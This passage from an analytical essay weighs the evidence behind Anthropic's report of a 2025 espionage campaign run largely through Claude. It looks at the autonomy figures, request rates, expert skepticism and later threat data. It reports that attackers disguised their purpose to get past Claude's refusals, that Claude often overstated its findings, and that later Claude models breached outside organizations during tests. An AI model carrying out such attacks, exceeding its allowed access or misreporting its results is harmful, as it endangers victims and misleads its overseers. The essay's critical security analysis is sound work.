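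The lack of public confirmation in these sources is weaker evidence against Anthropic than it may seem, because the company confirmed only a handful of breaches and victims of espionage often have legal and commercial reasons to stay silent. Agencies and firms that received the private indicators may also have found matches without announcing them. But the public case that the campaign happened depends heavily on Anthropic's own statements.

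### Indicators in the September 2026 report

By September 2026 Anthropic was publishing much more of the evidence that critics had asked for. In its threat report that month, Anthropic included indicators for five groups:

- GTG-20006, an espionage actor it linked to Russia
- GTG-50014, suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group
- GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked AI companies
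- GTG-50021, a group that sold fake access to Claude and stole its customers' credentials
- GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political organizations

The indicators for these cases include the network addresses the attackers' traffic came from, the places they sent stolen data, Telegram group identifiers, and domains they controlled. Much of this information comes from the attackers' own infrastructure, so an AI company can collect it without access to a victim's network.

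In one of the cases, GTG-20006 had tampered with hotel WiFi systems to deliver malware to guests. Anthropic also noted that Microsoft had described the same method in July 2026, so readers could compare Anthropic's account with Microsoft's, which they could not do with anything in the November report.

Lists of indicators, such as file hashes, have limits. For example, the group GTG-20006 had AI agents monitor whether security products could detect its malware and rebuild the malware until the products couldn't detect it. A published hash may be useful against such an attacker for only a short time, although it can still help establish what happened in the past.

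Anthropic gave no indicators for GTG-10007, a group of Chinese-speaking operators engaged in espionage, but it gave more specific evidence about who they were than it had for GTG-1002. It placed them in Changsha and identified two as undergraduates at a university in Hunan province. One had interned at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was interviewing for an offensive hacking role at another, QiAnXin. Despite this evidence, Anthropic did not call the group state-sponsored.

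Anthropic mentioned the November 2025 campaign only briefly in the cyber section of the September report, where it apparently relabelled the group GTG-10002. It included no indicators for that campaign there and did not refer readers to any published elsewhere.

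## How autonomous and how new was the attack?

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's claims about autonomy directly without session logs, but they can compare those claims with the other figures Anthropic released and with what its staff said about the human work involved.

### What does 80 to 90 percent measure?

Anthropic has described its 80 to 90 percent figure as a share of tactical work, of the whole campaign and of the campaign's tasks. At a security summit in April 2026, Jacob Klein described it as a share of "actions", according to SiliconANGLE's *Mythos remains a mystery as security world faces rising threats* (2026).

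The AI's share of the work depends heavily on the unit used to measure it. If every command counts as one action, a model that tries 500 stolen passwords has taken 500 actions and the person who chose the target has taken one, so a high percentage is easy to reach. If the unit is effort, choosing the target may count for much more. Anthropic put the humans' share at 10 to 20 percent of "total effort". That share and the AI's add up to 100 percent, but they may be measured in different units.

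Time is the only unit for which Anthropic published numbers that readers can work with. Its two timing examples give the following human shares, assuming that people reviewed Claude's work after it finished and not while it ran:

| Example | Shortest review, longest Claude run | Longest review, shortest Claude run | Both shortest | Both longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a vulnerability | 2 of 242 minutes (0.8%) | 10 of 70 minutes (14.3%) | 2 of 62 minutes (3.2%) | 10 of 250 minutes (4.0%) |
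| Extracting a database | 5 of 365 minutes (1.4%) | 20 of 140 minutes (14.3%) | 5 of 125 minutes (4.0%) | 20 of 380 minutes (5.3%) |

The human share is therefore between 1 and 14 percent. If longer jobs needed longer reviews, it was about 3 to 5 percent, which would make Claude's share higher than Anthropic's headline figure. The difference may be time operators spent choosing targets, giving instructions and checking false results, or Anthropic may have picked two examples that went unusually smoothly.

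Measuring work by elapsed time also overstates how autonomous a machine is. A person who runs an ordinary network scanner for four hours and then reads the results for five minutes has done only 2 percent of the work by this measure, but few people would call the scanner autonomous.

The timing examples also leave out the work of building the orchestration framework, which Klein told CyberScoop was "the hardest part of this entire system" and "human intensive". CyberScoop reported that connecting Claude to the hacking tools also took coding expertise and planning.

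Anthropic did not disclose how long the framework took to build, and counting that time could substantially raise the human share of the work. Suppose all 30 targets had gone through both of Anthropic's examples at the longest times given. Claude would have worked for 300 hours and the humans for 15, a human share of about 5 percent. If one programmer had also spent a 160-hour month on the framework, the human share would rise to 37 percent. Most of the attempts failed, so Claude probably spent fewer hours on these stages, which would raise the human share further.

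However, attackers can reuse a framework, so the work of building it matters less with each new target. "Once it was built, it was fairly easy," Klein said in April, according to SiliconANGLE. The 80 to 90 percent figure is plausible for running the attacks, but it probably overstates Claude's share of all the work the campaign required.

Like Graham, Klein estimated that the work would have taken a team of about ten people. If one operator with Claude replaced ten people, Claude did 90 percent of the work, which is the top of Anthropic's range. The two figures may be the same estimate in different forms, so one shouldn't count as confirmation of the other. They also match only if there was one operator. Anthropic wrote that operators handed work to one another, and with three operators the same calculation would give Claude 70 percent. Klein told CyberScoop that the operation was "not fully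 automatic or fully agentic" because it still needed a human operator.

### Do the request rates show autonomy?

Anthropic argued that the pace of the operation "proves the use of an autonomous model rather than interactive assistance". A peak of thousands of requests, often several per second, is good evidence that nobody typed or approved each one. It is weaker evidence of autonomy, in the sense of the model choosing what to do next, because a scanner working through a fixed list can send thousands of requests a second without making any choices.

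The request rate is also less striking because many instances of Claude were running at once. Twenty instances each making one request every ten seconds would together make two per second and reach 5,000 in about 42 minutes.

Anthropic also said that Claude took in far more data than it wrote, and considered this confirmation that Claude was analyzing stolen information and not writing explanations for people to review. But a model that summarizes long documents for a human reader also takes in far more than it writes.

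The individual steps Anthropic described are better evidence of autonomy than the attack's speed. Claude found a flaw in a server and wrote an exploit for it, and inside victims' networks it worked out which stolen credentials opened which systems. A fixed script can't easily do this, because each step depends on what the last one found. If the logs show that Claude made those choices, the attack was at least partly autonomous.

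### Old techniques and a new way of running them

Some skeptics compared Claude's role to that of Metasploit, a toolkit that has packaged known exploits for easy use since 2003. Metasploit made many attacks easier to run, but in their view it did not make hackers much more dangerous. Anthropic's account partly supports the comparison, since the attackers relied mostly on standard open-source tools.

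The comparison to Metasploit fits the attack's techniques well but its division of labor less well. A Metasploit user normally chooses an exploit, reads the result and decides what to try next. In Anthropic's account, Claude did much of this work, and people approved the main steps.

Mike Wilkes, an adjunct professor at Columbia University and NYU, called the attacks themselves "trivial and not scary" in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*. He thought what mattered was that the AI had largely driven the orchestration, which alarmed him. He compared the campaign to a "hello world" program, the trivial first program that beginners write to show that a language works.

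Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, doubted the 90 percent figure and called the operation "a hybrid model". She said AI mapped networks, wrote exploits and collected credentials while humans supervised critical decisions. Anthropic's full report describes a similar division of work, so she and the company disagree mainly about whether to call the attack autonomous.

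Mitrokotsa also told Live Science that existing frameworks and scripts could achieve similar efficiencies. She is probably right about scanning and trying passwords. Her argument is less convincing for writing an exploit for a newly found flaw or sorting stolen documents by intelligence value. Testing her claim would require running the same attack with and without a model, and Anthropic offered no such comparison.

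The basic design was not new either. Earlier in 2025, researchers at NYU had built a similar framework that used a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack, according to CyberScoop. The new part appeared to be that a state-sponsored group used such a framework to break into real organizations.

### Unreliable models and few breaches

Security researcher Dan Tentler refused to believe that attackers could get results from AI models that nobody else could. He said ordinary users had to put up with refusals and invented answers.

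Anthropic does explain the lack of refusals, saying the attackers had disguised their purpose. Others also got useful hacking work out of AI in 2025. CyberScoop noted that an AI tool from the startup XBOW had topped leaderboards at HackerOne, which runs programs that pay people to report security flaws.

Anthropic confirmed in July 2026 that three later Claude models had hacked into outside organizations during security tests, after accidentally getting access to the internet (Kelley, 2026, *Anthropic confirms its AI breached 3 organizations during testing*). These breaches make Tentler's argument hard to defend for the models of 2026, but they are weaker evidence about what attackers could do with Claude in September 2025.

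Tentler's point about invented answers fits Anthropic's account quite well, since the company admitted that Claude frequently overstated its findings. An agent can carry out most of an attack and still do much of the work badly. Seun Ajao, a data science lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, thought the company's account was probably overstated, but told Live Science that some of its details "ring true", including the need to correct Claude's false findings.

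How much these errors limit autonomy depends on how easily the attackers can catch them. An invented password fails at login, and the framework's callback tests showed whether an exploit had worked, so software could catch many mistakes without a person. But if Claude claims that a stolen file contains a critical discovery, somebody who knows the subject may have to read the file to check. Claude also made this kind of mistake, presenting public information as important findings. The problem was therefore probably most serious in data collection, where Anthropic reported the most autonomy.

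Critics also pointed to the low success rate. If "a handful" means three to five, the attackers broke into 10 to 17 percent of their roughly 30 targets. There is no figure to compare this with for how often a skilled human team would have broken into the same organizations. Anthropic was also banning the attackers' accounts as it found them, which may have cut some attempts short.

A later case doesn't provide a baseline either. The hacktivist GTG-50029 got into at least 14 of 42 targets in 2026, according to Anthropic. But those targets included political parties, media organizations and think tanks, which may have had weaker defenses than large technology companies and banks.

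In a March 2026 talk at the RSA security conference, Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency, described the case as a Rorschach test, in which people see different things. His own reaction was that the attack worked, according to Joyce Cyber's *RSA Vulnerability Talk Coverage* (2026). He emphasized scale and patience, because a machine can keep reviewing code without tiring until it finds a vulnerability.

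This is a good answer to the complaint about the success rate, since a few breaches of important organizations may be all a spy agency wants. But it doesn't help show how much of the work Claude did. Joyce also started from Anthropic's report, so his talk did not independently confirm the breaches.

### What the 2026 evidence adds

In its November 2025 web summary, Anthropic predicted that many more attackers would use the techniques it had described. That prediction could have come true even if Anthropic had exaggerated the 2025 attack, because models improved quickly over the following year.

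Anthropic discussed the espionage case again in June 2026, in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). The report matched the activity of 832 banned accounts to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. It also gave each actor a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding scores for the threat the actor posed, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact.

GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100. It had used 30 techniques, more than the median of 16 but fewer than several low-risk actors. Guru and colleagues concluded that the group stood out because it used an agent to chain many stages of an attack together, which is essentially Wilkes's argument.

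The score is not independent evidence for that conclusion. Anthropic designed the scoring system and applied it to activity it had already judged to be highly autonomous, so a high score was to be expected. Guru and colleagues found that the top six actors stayed in the same order when they left technical sophistication out of the score, but the other parts were still Anthropic's own assessments. They also wrote that GTG-1002 had compromised critical infrastructure, but gave no further details. The November report had not mentioned this.

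GTG-1002's way of working appears to have been unusual compared with the other accounts in the study. Of the 832 accounts, 69 percent used AI to develop malware or other capabilities, but only 6.5 percent (54 accounts) used it for lateral movement. The study year began in March 2025, and the share of actors at medium risk or above rose from 33 percent in the first half to 56 percent in the second.

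These percentages may not hold for attackers in general, because Anthropic studied only accounts that it had caught and banned and whose activity it knew in enough detail to classify. Guru and colleagues acknowledged that better detection may have contributed to the rise in risk scores.

The study also could not include attackers who used other companies' models or ran open ones on their own machines. Lawfare's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They’re Happening* (2026) warned about such blind spots and noted that Anthropic caught the 2025 campaign only because it happened on a platform the company monitored. Much of the public evidence came from AI companies. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cited the companies' own security analyses when it described growing evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks.

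In September 2026, Anthropic reported that the campaign's methods had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. It added that anyone could now get much of the same software by downloading public frameworks such as PentAGI. Later attackers could therefore skip much of the work that Klein had called the hardest part. In one criminal case, AI agents did nearly all the work of copying more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for the accounts of over 40 companies in about 34 hours.

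However, Anthropic chose these cases as the most notable it had found and said they were not typical misuse. Finding the method among spies, criminals and hacktivists does not show how common it was in any of those groups. Anthropic also reported that people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. In several of the most serious breaches, a person directed every step, so greater autonomy does not reliably indicate a more harmful attack.

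Academic researchers found much less change among ordinary cybercriminals. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) collected 97,895 threads posted on cybercrime forums between November 2022 and December 2025, and read a sample of about 3,200 closely. They found little evidence that AI was disrupting the technical side of cybercrime. Coding assistants mostly helped people who already had skills, while beginners found ready-made scripts more useful. They also considered "vibe hacking" a misleading term, because most of what the model does is fairly basic programming.

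The forum study is limited because Hughes and colleagues did not set out to study state hackers or organized crime groups. They also acknowledged that people who use AI effectively may have reasons not to post about it. Their main sample ended less than a month after Anthropic published the espionage case. When they extended the data into 2026, they found a rapid rise in discussion of Claude, though this doesn't show that criminals are using it successfully.

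On 3 November 2026, Richard Horne, chief executive of the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. He said this was "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers could find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a much larger scale. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

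Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) explained in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC thought AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. But the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and their tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker would otherwise lack. On 1 December the agency went further in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026), which emphasized the progress of the most advanced models.

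The NCSC's reports are good evidence from outside Anthropic that the company's forecast was right, but much weaker evidence for its account of GTG-1002, because they concern attacks a year later, when attackers had better models. The NCSC also traced many of the new attacks to frameworks built for legitimate security testing, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Attackers could have adopted those tools without copying anything from the 2025 campaign.
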